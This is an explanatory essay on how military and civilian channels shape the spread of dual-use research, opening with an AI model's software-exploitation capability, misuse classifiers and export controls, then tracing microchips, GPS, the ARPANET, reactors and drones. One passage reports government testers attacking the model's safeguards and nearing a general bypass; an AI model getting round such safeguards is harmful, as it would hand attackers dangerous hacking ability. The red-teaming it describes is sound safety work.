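# How military and civilian channels affect the spread of dual-use AI research

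## What a research channel is and what it can change

Dual-use research produces results that serve both civilian and military purposes, or both helpful and harmful ones. Examples include work on uranium enrichment and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Every piece of such research passes through a channel, the set of institutions that fund it, test it, buy it and decide who may see it. Defence ministries, armed services and defence intelligence agencies run military channels, while companies, universities and non-defence agencies run civilian ones. The choice of channel may affect how fast protective methods reach the people who need them and dangerous abilities reach rivals and criminals.

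A laboratory that finds a way to make AI discover flaws in software, and also a way to block misuse of it, must decide who should hold each. Anthropic, an American AI company, faced roughly this problem in April 2026. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to about 50 organisations, most of which build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair their own flaws first.

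On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it judged that it had them and released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, a weaker model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, went to vetted defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company had gone from restricting the capability to a handful of organisations to selling a public version.

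The model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws is a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm in the wrong hands. The classifiers are a safety technique, meaning a method that makes accidents, misuse or behaviour against the operators' intent less likely. These labels also depend on who is using the technology. Finding flaws is protective when a maintainer repairs them, which is why Anthropic gave maintainers access first.

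Diffusion is the spread of a technique from its first users to others, including the know-how to use it. People can use a machine without knowing how to make one. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes a "black box" arrangement at enrichment plants in the United States and France. The operators run centrifuges from Urenco, an Anglo-Dutch-German consortium, but never learn the classified details of the design. A customer who uses an AI model over the internet is in much the same position, able to run the model without learning how to build it.

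AI is unusually dual-use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the gap between its civilian and military applications is very small, and many of the weapon systems they survey rely on models and tools from civilian research. Nuclear technology, by contrast, came from military research. The US government first sponsored the light water reactor, now a standard design for power stations, to propel submarines.

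### The parts of a channel

"Military or civilian?" sounds like one decision. It is really at least five, and different parties can make them:

- Who funds the work?
- Who owns the result?
- Who may see it?
- Who tests it?
- Who buys or uses it first?

Laser enrichment of uranium shows that privately owned technology meant for civilian use can still be secret. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed its process, apparently as a purely private venture at first. USEC, a private company that the US government had created to lead domestic enrichment, later gave financial help, and General Electric acquired the rights in 2006. The firms hoped to profit from the process in the civilian nuclear industry, but US classification rules limited its details to people with government clearance.

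The plant's proliferation risk received less scrutiny than one might expect. A commercial plant might have encouraged other countries to develop laser enrichment, which might have given them a route to a bomb that inspectors would struggle to detect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant in 2012, but held that its own role in preventing proliferation was limited to procedures for handling classified information. No other part of the government took up the question. According to Acton, General Electric's own joint venture with Hitachi was the only body with detailed knowledge of the process that tried to analyse the risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

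Access rules can change overnight while the rest of a channel stays the same. Anthropic, a civilian company, kept ownership of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government applied export controls to them on 12 June 2026, three days after their launch. The controls barred foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026).

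Several institutions can test the same model. Anthropic's staff, outside firms and bug hunters all attacked Fable 5's safeguards. The AI Security Institute, the British government's civilian AI testing body, also attacked them and made progress towards a general bypass in a brief first session. Researchers from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards during the export-control dispute. Whether to share such findings with outsiders is a separate decision, and in 2026 the US government classified part of its model testing.

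The first buyer matters because early users get a head start in protection and know-how. For Mythos Preview, those users included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In October 2026, Anthropic widened access beyond the original partners by opening three tiers to which security teams could apply.

### Military does not mean secret, and civilian does not mean open

Defence money often produces public results. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a two-year contest with its civilian health counterpart, ARPA-H, for AI systems that find and patch software flaws on their own. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. University researchers and private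 companies built the systems, and AI companies donated the use of their models. DARPA says all seven finalists' systems are now open source. *SoK* (2026), an outside study of the contest, examines what drove the systems' performance and where they still fall short.

This openness has a basis in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a US presidential directive on federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, whichever agency pays. It commits the government to leaving the results unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they must decide on it before awarding the money. The Pentagon also screens who takes part. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, a law firm's briefing, describes rules from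 March 2026 under which Pentagon offices review proposed fundamental research for risks of foreign influence. Projects that undergo this review can still publish all their findings.

The 1985 directive also states that industrial results ordinarily stay restricted "for proprietary or national security reasons", and AI companies keep many trade secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much the developers of large AI models disclose, found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. New indicators and newly added companies may account for some of the fall, but they less easily explain why the average is so low. Companies that were once relatively open may not remain so. Among six developers scored in all three editions, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency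 Index* shows Meta and OpenAI dropping from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025.

### The safeguard lead

For safety, a good deal turns on the order in which things arrive. *Differential technology development* (2022) makes the general case: it can be worth delaying technologies that increase a risk and hurrying along those that reduce it. For a single piece of research, a subtraction captures the idea. Start a clock on the day the laboratory has both results. Let *s* be the time until other developers adopt the safety technique, and *c* the time until rivals or criminals have the capability it guards against. Then:

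safeguard lead = *c* − *s*

A positive lead means that protection arrives before the threat, while a negative lead means that attackers have the capability for a period before other developers adopt the protection.

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the subtraction works.

| Route | *s* (years) | *c* (years) | Safeguard lead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: publish both | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
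| Fully classified: publish neither | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Split: publish the safeguard, hold back the capability | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2 |

On the open route, everyone can read both results. Other developers install the safeguard within six months, and criminals need a year to get the capability working. Classification delays the criminals by another year and a half, but it delays the other developers by two and a half years because most of their engineers lack the clearance to read about the method. The secret route therefore does worse than the open one, since criminals can get the capability working before other developers install the safeguard.

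So secrecy helps only if it delays the capability more than the safeguard. In the example, the classified route would match the open one if *s* were two years instead of three. A military channel might achieve that by clearing outside engineers quickly or declassifying the safeguard early.

Delay is also more valuable when people use the time to develop safeguards. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, includes a version in which people can make a harmful technology safe over time, but are no more likely to succeed, and may be less likely, once it is in wide use. Going slowly then has two benefits, since society learns about the risk and has time to reduce it. The second benefit disappears if nobody works on the safeguard while the capability stays secret.

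Secrecy also cannot make *c* longer than rivals would take to discover the same thing themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, treat this as part of "counterfactual possession", meaning what attackers would come to know even without publication. Suppose rivals would take one year regardless. The classified route then has a lead of 1 − 3 = −2 years, and the split route has 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 years, no better than full openness. The real figure for AI hacking skill may be about one year. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. This forecast comes from one company with a product to sell. If it is roughly right, no secrecy rule could have added much to *c*, and a channel could mainly have changed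 *s*.

Publication does not reduce *s* to zero either. DARPA offered another $1.4 million in prizes for getting its contest's systems into real software, but after the contest ended, Cybersecurity Dive still described efforts to connect with infrastructure operators and their suppliers as "nascent". Some of the delay depends on the technology and has little to do with the channel. Shevlane and Dafoe compare software patches, which often install themselves over the internet, with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete fix for the locks was to replace the master-key systems building by building.

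Treating *c* as one number hides differences between attackers. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A well-funded state laboratory may reach the capability on the same date whichever route the research takes, while a criminal gang may depend entirely on what others publish. So the same decision can leave a negative lead against the state and a comfortable one against the gang.

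For some capabilities, no adequate safeguard exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a better bunker. *s* then has no end date, the subtraction is no use, and the remaining option is to slow the capability itself. States sometimes do this by not building it, a strategy Acton calls "desist and discourage". Acton's example is the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, which separates out plutonium. For most of the period since 1976, the United States has refrained from reprocessing and urged other states to do the same.

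The split route looks best in the table because of the assumption that publishing the safeguard does not reveal the capability. A careful reader may learn a good deal about certain attacks from a detailed account of how to block them. If readers learned enough to bring *c* back down to one year, the split route's lead would shrink from two years to six months, the same as publishing everything. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that such separations could last, writing that a division into useful and harmful subjects "would probably diffuse into nothing in a decade" (quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). However, a decade is several times longer than any of the delays in the example.

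## When defence led and when commerce led

The American armed forces and NASA were the first to buy microchips in large quantities. Defence money also paid for the forerunner of the internet, satellite navigation, and the reactor design that most nuclear power stations now use. Economists call this movement of technology from defence work into civilian use spin-off. By the 1980s, electronics technology mostly moved the other way, from civilian markets into weapons, which economists call spin-on.

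### The first customers for microchips

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a single piece of silicon. Bell Labs, the civilian research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for a substitute for the relays in AT&T's network. Its managers worried that the military would classify the device and keep it out of civilian markets. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation history of the industry, reports that they told the armed forces only a week before the public announcement. They could wait that long because the government had not funded the work.

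The armed forces raised no objection and soon helped to spread the transistor. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) describes a September 1951 symposium at Bell Labs attended by 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. The military helped pay for the proceedings and distributed 3,000 copies at public expense.

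AT&T had its own reasons to share transistor technology. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) argue that the company bet that other firms' improvements would be worth more to its telephone business than a monopoly on the transistor. Mowery also points to the Justice Department's 1949 antitrust suit, which made high licence fees risky. After the suit was settled in 1956, AT&T licensed its patents to any firm at nominal rates. The military was therefore buying from an industry whose basic technology was already open, so defence orders alone do not explain how the industry developed afterwards.

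The military's main contribution was to pay high prices early. Most early transistors used germanium, which was cheap and good enough for radios and hearing aids. Silicon transistors worked over a wider range of temperatures, which mattered in missiles and aircraft, so military buyers took them even though they sold for an average of $17.81 each in 1957, against $1.85 for germanium. By 1965, according to figures that Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce, annual sales of silicon transistors had risen from 1 million to 274.5 million and the average price had dropped to 86 cents.

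Sources disagree about how much more the military paid for transistors. Langlois and Steinmueller cite an estimate that the armed forces paid four times the civilian price in the late 1950s, while Slomovic cites Commerce Department data that put the military price at about double. Some of the price difference presumably reflects the better devices that the military bought.

Integrated circuits developed in a similar way. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958 with little or no government money, but the company hoped to sell to the military. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize because it led the company to invest its own funds. Private buyers were sceptical. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, left integrated circuits out of its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance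 computer, and shortly afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile's guidance system.

Each Apollo computer needed about 4,000 chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the programme's total was 200,000, at $20 to $30 each, and Minuteman overtook Apollo as the largest single buyer in 1965. EEJournal reports that the price the Apollo designers at MIT paid Fairchild, a Californian manufacturer, fell from $43.50 per chip for their first 100 in February 1962 to $29.10 for the next 200 in April.

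Figures in Slomovic make it possible to separate the government's purchases from everyone else's:

| Year | US chips sold to the government ($ million) | US chips sold to all other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

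Other counts differ in detail. Mowery, for example, puts the government's share at 55 per cent in 1965 and 10 per cent by 1978. The economist John Tilton, whose 1971 study is the source of several of these early figures, put the average price of a chip at about $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968.

The price fell largely because manufacturers learned by producing. They spoiled fewer chips and worked faster as they gained experience, and Tilton found that each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20 to 30 per cent. At 25 per cent, ten doublings would bring the cost of a $50 chip down to:

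$50 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ $2.82

The first few doublings require few chips, but those chips are very expensive, and a firm without a committed customer cannot be sure of selling them. Government agencies bought about $54 million of the $61 million worth shipped from 1962 to 1964. Their purchases then grew every year, but their share shrank because commercial buyers arrived once the price was low enough.

The table groups NASA, a civilian agency, with the armed forces. Apollo is evidence that a civilian buyer could play the same role as a military one if it cared more about weight and reliability than about price.

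### How purchase contracts spread know-how

Cheap chips spread the use of the technology but were not enough to spread the ability to make it. An unusual requirement in military contracts helped do that. If a missile depends on one company's chip, production trouble at that company can hold up the missile. The armed forces therefore required each supplier to develop a "second source", another American manufacturer that could make an electronically and functionally identical part. According to Mowery, firms complied by exchanging designs and sharing enough knowledge of their processes for the copy to match the original.

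Some of that was tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. Companies usually guard it closely, but Slomovic found that second-sourcing caused little ill will. A small firm with a new product could reassure customers by having a larger firm make it too. It could also earn money by copying another firm's product while it built a market for its own.

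The armed forces were also willing to buy from newcomers. Ran (2007), in *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises*, cites 1959 figures from Mowery and the economist Richard Nelson. AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight established makers of vacuum tubes, the older technology, received 78 per cent of government research funding but made only 37 per cent of semiconductor sales. New firms made 69 per cent of sales to the military. Western European defence ministries, by contrast, spent most of their research and purchasing money on established suppliers.

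Research contracts have a weaker record than purchases. The Navy paid for Project Tinkertoy, which automated circuit assembly but was obsolete by the time it ended. The Army then spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on a miniaturisation scheme called Micromodule. Neither project produced the integrated circuit. Slomovic quotes a 1977 MIT study which found that "substantially none" of the major innovations in semiconductors came directly from defence-sponsored projects.

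Companies had been willing to give up some secrets to win a missile contract, but they later declined to share manufacturing know-how when the government offered a research subsidy instead of a purchase order. In 1987, 14 American companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium, and the federal government at first paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Mowery reports that the original plan, in which direct competitors would pool sensitive manufacturing know-how, was never carried out. The consortium turned instead to cooperation between chip makers and their equipment suppliers.

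It is hard to say how much difference the military made. Slomovic thinks the industry would probably have emerged anyway, and that government involvement may at best have brought it forward by a few years. Langlois and Steinmueller give the military a larger role. They argue that without the revenue from military orders, American firms would have developed the technology at about the same pace as firms in Europe and Japan, and in similar directions. The two views are closer than they look, because a few years matters little to whether chips would exist at all but a lot to how fast a technique spreads.

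### The internet, satellite navigation and reactors

Mowery writes that the American military had also tried to get technical information about early computers to a broad industrial and academic audience, unlike the British and Soviet militaries. It apparently expected to need a large industry to draw on. The plans for one partly military-funded machine at Princeton circulated so widely that other institutions built at least five "clones" of it.

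The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, took this openness further. ARPA, the Pentagon agency now called DARPA, paid for the network. A private firm in Massachusetts built the switching computers, and university researchers did much of the work on the protocols, the rules by which machines exchange data. The network carried its first message in October 1969. Its designers circulated their proposals freely as "requests for comments", and other engineers could build on them without buying a licence. In 1983 the network switched to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses, and the Pentagon moved its operational traffic to a separate network. ARPA also funded work at Berkeley on a version of TCP/IP for Unix, an operating system that many universities already ran.

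The military funded this channel, but access to it was almost as open as in a civilian one. It worked partly because the Pentagon had little to lose. A communication protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and the armed forces could keep their own messages secret without keeping the protocol secret.

Satellite navigation was riskier to share, because an enemy could use a civilian signal to guide missiles. The Pentagon began developing the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973 and launched the first satellite in 1978. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board, and the Reagan administration promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS for free. The system broadcast an encrypted military signal and an open civilian one. From 1990 the Air Force deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a practice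 called selective availability, which made positions wrong by up to about 100 metres.

The degradation lasted ten years, and users worked around it for much of that time. A ground station that knows its exact location can measure the error in the satellite signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations for ships, so one part of the government was cancelling out the error another part had added. The degradation also caused problems for the armed forces. In the Gulf War of 1990–91 they had too few military receivers, so they bought thousands of civilian ones and switched the degradation off so that their troops could navigate. President Clinton ended the degradation permanently in May 2000, and accuracy immediately improved roughly tenfold.

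GPS spread through a military channel because the government paid the full cost of the satellites and charged nothing for the signal. A private company would have struggled to charge for it. The government's attempt to withhold precision from civilians delayed their access somewhat, but the technique for correcting the signal was simple, and civilian demand gave people a strong reason to develop it.

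In nuclear power, the first customer, the US Navy, shaped reactor design. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and the Navy's programme under Hyman Rickover chose pressurised ordinary water as the coolant. Westinghouse built such a reactor for the *Nautilus*, which went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but later replaced it with a water-cooled one.

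When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to Rickover's group and Westinghouse, which adapted the naval technology for a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, that started up in December 1957. By then the Navy had paid for years of engineering, trained the people and established the suppliers, and the enrichment plants built for the bomb programme could supply the fuel. In the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric offered utilities complete light-water stations at fixed prices, and lost money on many of them to win the market. France had developed its own gas-cooled design but switched to light water at the end of the decade.

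A reactor in a power station on land doesn't need to fit inside a hull, and engineers still disagree about whether light water was the best choice for it. Military demand had similarly steered chip makers towards silicon. That choice turned out well for civilians too, because silicon suited the planar process, the batch method that made chips cheap, and germanium did not. A first customer with unusual needs may leave everyone else with a good design or an awkward one, but either is hard to displace once production experience has lowered its cost.

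### How commercial electronics overtook defence

By the 1970s, Mowery writes, chips made to military specifications often lagged behind commercial ones in performance. Military and aerospace buyers accounted for about 10 per cent of American semiconductor sales by 1979, down from half in 1960. Slomovic lists several things that put manufacturers off military work: chips had to survive extreme temperatures and radiation and pass a strict reliability programme, suppliers had to keep making the same part for the whole life of a weapon, far longer than a commercial product lasted, and the size of orders swung unpredictably. A company could avoid these problems by selling to computer makers.

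The Pentagon responded by starting the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits programme (VHSIC) around 1980. The first phase aimed for chips five times better than the best then in any laboratory, with features 1.25 thousandths of a millimetre across. The second phase aimed for features of 0.5 thousandths and a further 20-fold improvement. The Pentagon preferred to give contracts to military electronics firms because it expected them to use the chips in weapons, and it encouraged them to team up with commercial chip makers.

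Assessments of the results conflict. Slomovic, writing in 1988 while the programme was still running, reports that it met its first-phase goals and that all six contractors delivered working systems, though only IBM did so on time. Mowery, writing two decades later, concludes that the programme failed to meet its objectives, after lasting ten years instead of six and costing nearly $900 million instead of about $200 million. Both can be right, because working chips are of little military use until they are installed. By 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving new circuit cards with the chips. Contractors blamed weapons managers for being unwilling to risk their schedules on an expensive and untried part, a risk the Air Force had taken with Minuteman in 1962.

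Secrecy rules made matters worse. The Pentagon feared that the Soviet Union would copy the chips, so it restricted both their commercial use and the publication of technical data. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, two of the largest commercial manufacturers, cited possible security restrictions as a reason to stay out. The companies that took part had invested about $300 million of their own money and wanted to sell to civilians, but the Pentagon wanted to limit such sales. It also wanted the companies to share what they had learned with other defence contractors, which they did not want to do. IBM avoided sharing by combining its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the government could not force it to disclose. Meanwhile, Intel was preparing a commercial processor with more than a million transistors without any of the programme's money.

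VHSIC's restricted hardware went into few weapons at first, but the open design language it paid for, VHDL, spread widely. VHDL gave engineers a common way to describe what a complicated chip should do before anyone built it. Carlson, in *With All Due Respect, It's the Process, Stupid*, quotes the programme's 1990 final report, which credits the language and related design tools with breaking through "major integrated circuit complexity barriers". VHDL became a public engineering standard in 1987 and a normal tool of the commercial chip industry, where designers still use it.

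Disappointments of this kind contributed to a wider debate about spin-off. In *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), John Alic, Lewis Branscomb and their co-authors disputed the assumption that defence research enriches the civilian economy automatically and at no extra cost. They argued that turning a military technology into something civilians would buy usually took years of further investment, and that the famous direct conversions had always been exceptions. Even the microwave oven, a favourite example of spin-off, took 20 years to reach ordinary kitchens. Raytheon, which made tubes for wartime radar, sold its first oven in 1947, but the countertop model appeared only in 1967.

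Private firms made the main inventions in chips, and Slomovic found that military devices were transferred directly into civilian products only in some cases. More often, suppliers used their experience from military orders to design different chips for commercial customers. This was still a large benefit from defence spending, but it depended on companies serving both markets and on contracts that allowed them to.

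The Technology Reinvestment Project, which the Clinton administration launched in 1993, tried to build those links deliberately. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996) describes its purpose as integrating the commercial and military industrial bases to make weapons more affordable and American industry more competitive. Companies had to pay at least half the cost of each project, a rule meant to ensure that they saw a market for the result. Critics in Congress called it industrial policy in disguise. After the Republicans won both houses in 1994, they cut its funding and soon ended it, before many of its projects had time to result in weapons or commercial products.

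The idea of relying on civilian suppliers lasted beyond the project, as did the resulting dependence on them. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) warned that the Pentagon could no longer take its supply of the most advanced commercial chips for granted.

### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones are a clear recent case of spin-on. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, soldiers on both sides flew camera drones that DJI, a Chinese company, had designed for hobbyists and film-makers. They used the drones to find targets and correct artillery fire, and later to drop grenades. Ukrainian workshops later built attack drones from racing-drone parts for a few hundred dollars each. Consumer purchases had already brought down the cost of small cameras, batteries, motors and flight controllers, as Air Force and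 NASA purchases had once done for chips.

But anyone can buy consumer products. DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept arriving through resellers. China then restricted exports of some drones and components in 2023, which reminded both armies that China controlled the supply. Spin-on gave Ukraine useful equipment far faster than a normal weapons programme could have, but Russia got much the same equipment at about the same time.

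Drone hardware came from the civilian channel, but knowledge of how to use it under fire now spreads from a military one. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) cites reports that Ukrainian drone and AI systems routinely outperform those from Western companies because Ukraine can test and change them on the battlefield. Gulf states and the US military have called in Ukrainian specialists to help defend against Iranian drones. Bego adds that the role of AI is easy to overstate, since in most of these drones it helps a human pilot lock on to a target or get past jamming.

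### Who leads in AI

Commercial spending on AI is far larger than any spending in the earlier cases. According to Bego, the largest American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres, computing power and other infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon requested about $179 billion for all its research, development and testing for fiscal year 2026, less than two-thirds as much.

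These sums measure different things. The companies are mostly buying data centres, some of which will run ordinary cloud services, while the Pentagon's figure covers everything from fighter aircraft to medical research. The gap in AI spending alone is probably wider, because only a small part of the Pentagon's research money goes to AI.

The Pentagon is also a modest customer. Bego cites an estimate that it signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, or about $11 billion a year. That is a small fraction of what the companies now spend on infrastructure. When the government was buying nearly every chip, its specifications became the industry's. A safety requirement in a Pentagon AI contract does not automatically spread to the rest of the industry in this way, and a developer that finds it too burdensome can stay out, as Intel did with VHSIC.

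AI also doesn't need a military buyer to fund its expensive early years. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a history of the military's part in microelectronics, calls the armed forces a "growing, price-insensitive customer". Investors and the large technology companies now fill that role for AI, paying for data centres before they know whether the returns will justify them. Defence money might matter more if they lost patience. Bego reports that investors are becoming more sceptical and that the biggest spenders are already pursuing government contracts and support. But Bego also thinks a market correction could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper, open-source ones.

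The Pentagon's AI contracts also do less to spread know-how than its chip contracts did. Under second-sourcing, a chip's original maker had to teach another company to make the same chip, so that the Pentagon was protected if one supplier dropped out. The Pentagon's internal AI platform, launched in December 2025, offered models from several competing companies, which gives it the same protection. But these models only have to do similar work, so their developers don't need to teach each other anything.

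Bego nevertheless argues that rising defence investment could pull AI back towards security priorities. Private investment in defence companies exceeded $48 billion in 2025, and governments increasingly treat military spending as a way to build their own AI industries. Technology companies that once avoided military work now seek it. Bego expects these closer ties to make foreign customers distrustful over time and to encourage countries to build separate and perhaps incompatible AI systems. Companies and governments that depend on each other may also feel pressure to remove safeguards and deploy AI too early.

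Bego presents this path as possible but speculative. The historical analogy behind it is also loose. Bell Labs and Texas Instruments made the key semiconductor inventions largely with their own money, though Bego traces semiconductors, like GPS and the internet, to government contracts. Defence agencies shaped the semiconductor industry by buying most of its output, and they are nowhere near that position in AI. The argument may fit smaller countries better, since a defence ministry can still be the largest customer of a young national AI industry. Bego's example is South Korea, which now has a substantial arms export industry after its government drew big companies into arms production.

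In the United States, security priorities can also affect AI companies without any purchase, as they did through the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5.

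## How far defence-funded knowledge spreads

Microchips, satellite navigation and the internet are famous partly because they spread to civilian use. Fewer historians study defence technologies that stayed military, so the well-known cases cannot show how often defence research reaches civilians, or whether the same money would have achieved more if spent on civilian research. Economists have studied these questions using patents, budgets and company records, and their results seem to conflict. Later inventors cite military patents about as often as comparable civilian ones, and defence funding appears to attract private research funding, but only civilian research shows a clear long-run gain in productivity.

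### Citations to military patents

Patent applicants must list the earlier inventions relevant to their own. If many later patents cite an invention, the idea behind it has probably spread. Most specialists expected military inventions to receive few citations, because classification and export controls restrict information about them and armed forces often demand performance that civilian buyers will not pay for.

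*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) tested this expectation on patents filed between 2006 and 2010 by the 35 organisations most active in military patenting, including Boeing, Raytheon, Thales and the US Navy. Schmid counted each invention once, even if it was patented in several countries, which gave 17,735 inventions, 2,112 of them military. The classification came from subject experts who sort patents by hand, because the simpler method of taking everything filed under "weapons" would have included unrelated inventions such as an electronic dart game from Sega.

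The average invention had collected 2.3 citations, and 43 per cent had none. Schmid found that military inventions received about 3 per cent fewer citations than civilian ones, after allowing for the year, the breadth of the invention, the size of its field and the number of countries where the owner sought protection. This gap could easily be chance, as the reported figures imply a margin of error from about 11 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. When American patents were excluded, the gap was about 10 per cent, with a margin from 21 per cent fewer to 2 per cent more. A large gap therefore looks unlikely in the full sample, but a moderate one remains possible outside the United States.

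Ownership made no clear difference either. Military patents that belonged to a government agency spread about as well as those that belonged to companies.

Schmid doesn't deny that the barriers exist. One possible explanation, which Schmid offers for others to test, is that military money favours technologies with unusually many uses, such as computers and aircraft, and that their wide appeal makes up for the restrictions.

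The result may not mean that military research spreads as well as civilian research, because both groups of patents come from the same 35 organisations. Schmid chose them that way to avoid comparing very different kinds of companies, but if military work makes a company's whole output more inward-looking, its civilian patents will also spread less and the comparison will miss the effect. There is some evidence of this. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) found that the quality of the largest American defence contractors' innovation has declined relative to the rest of the private sector in recent decades, while the contractors merged and their profits grew. Similarly, LSE's *Bottom-up reforms to open up defense research contracting leads to greater innovation* (2021) quotes a 2019 Pentagon memo that describes a "technologically isolated defense industrial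 base".

Schmid also gives every citation equal weight, so a company that builds on its own earlier weapon adds as much to the total as an unrelated company that builds on it for a civilian product. The argument for this is that knowledge moving between weapons makers also strengthens the economy, which may be true, but that movement is not spin-off. Civilian patents also tend to cite military inventions later than other military patents do, so a simple total hides some of the delay.

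Classified inventions are a bigger problem. An invention under a secrecy order, as thousands were during the Second World War, cannot collect public citations. It doesn't appear in the data as a zero. It doesn't appear at all, and this makes military technology look more widely used than it is. Suppose that 80 of every 100 military inventions are public and average 2.3 citations, while the other 20 are secret and have none. A researcher would see an average of 2.3, but the true figure would be:

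(80 × 2.3 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 1.84

That is a fifth lower. The 80–20 split is invented, and Schmid had no way to find the real one. But a hidden gap of this size would be several times the 3 per cent gap in the public data.

### Does defence money attract private money?

Critics of defence research have long worried that it takes engineers away from civilian work. If an industry has a limited supply of good engineers, a new missile programme may hire them away from companies working on other things. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money leads companies to spend more of their own.

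In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) looked for both effects in two datasets. One covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, from 1987 to 2009. The other follows French firms from 1980 to 2015 and records which received defence research money.

Comparing private research in industries that receive more and less public money can mislead. A government may favour an industry that is already booming, which makes the money look more effective than it is, or rescue a struggling one, which makes the money look useless. The economists therefore needed changes in public funding that were unrelated to how research in the industry was going.

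Wars, elections and terrorist attacks provide such changes, because they raise or lower a country's whole defence research budget, and some industries consistently depend on that budget more than others. Suppose a government responds to an attack by raising the budget from €1 billion to €1.2 billion. If aerospace normally receives 30 per cent of the money and textiles 1 per cent, the predicted increase is €60 million for aerospace and €2 million for textiles. The attack has nothing to do with whether aerospace engineers had good ideas that year, so if private aerospace research then grows faster than expected from the industry's record and its foreign counterparts, the public money is a likely cause.

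Economists call a prediction used in this way an instrumental variable. In the OECD data, Moretti and colleagues used a blend of the American and French divisions of the money, weighted by how closely each country's patents resembled those of the United States or France. They did not use the country's own division because a government might change it to help a favourite industry.

The study found that public funding crowded in private funding, with a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research leading to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research. The 2019 draft put the second figure at 4.3 per cent, so the estimate depends somewhat on how the model is built. American aerospace received about $3.0 billion of defence research money in 2002, which by the later estimate implies another $1.9 billion from companies, or 64 cents for each public dollar.

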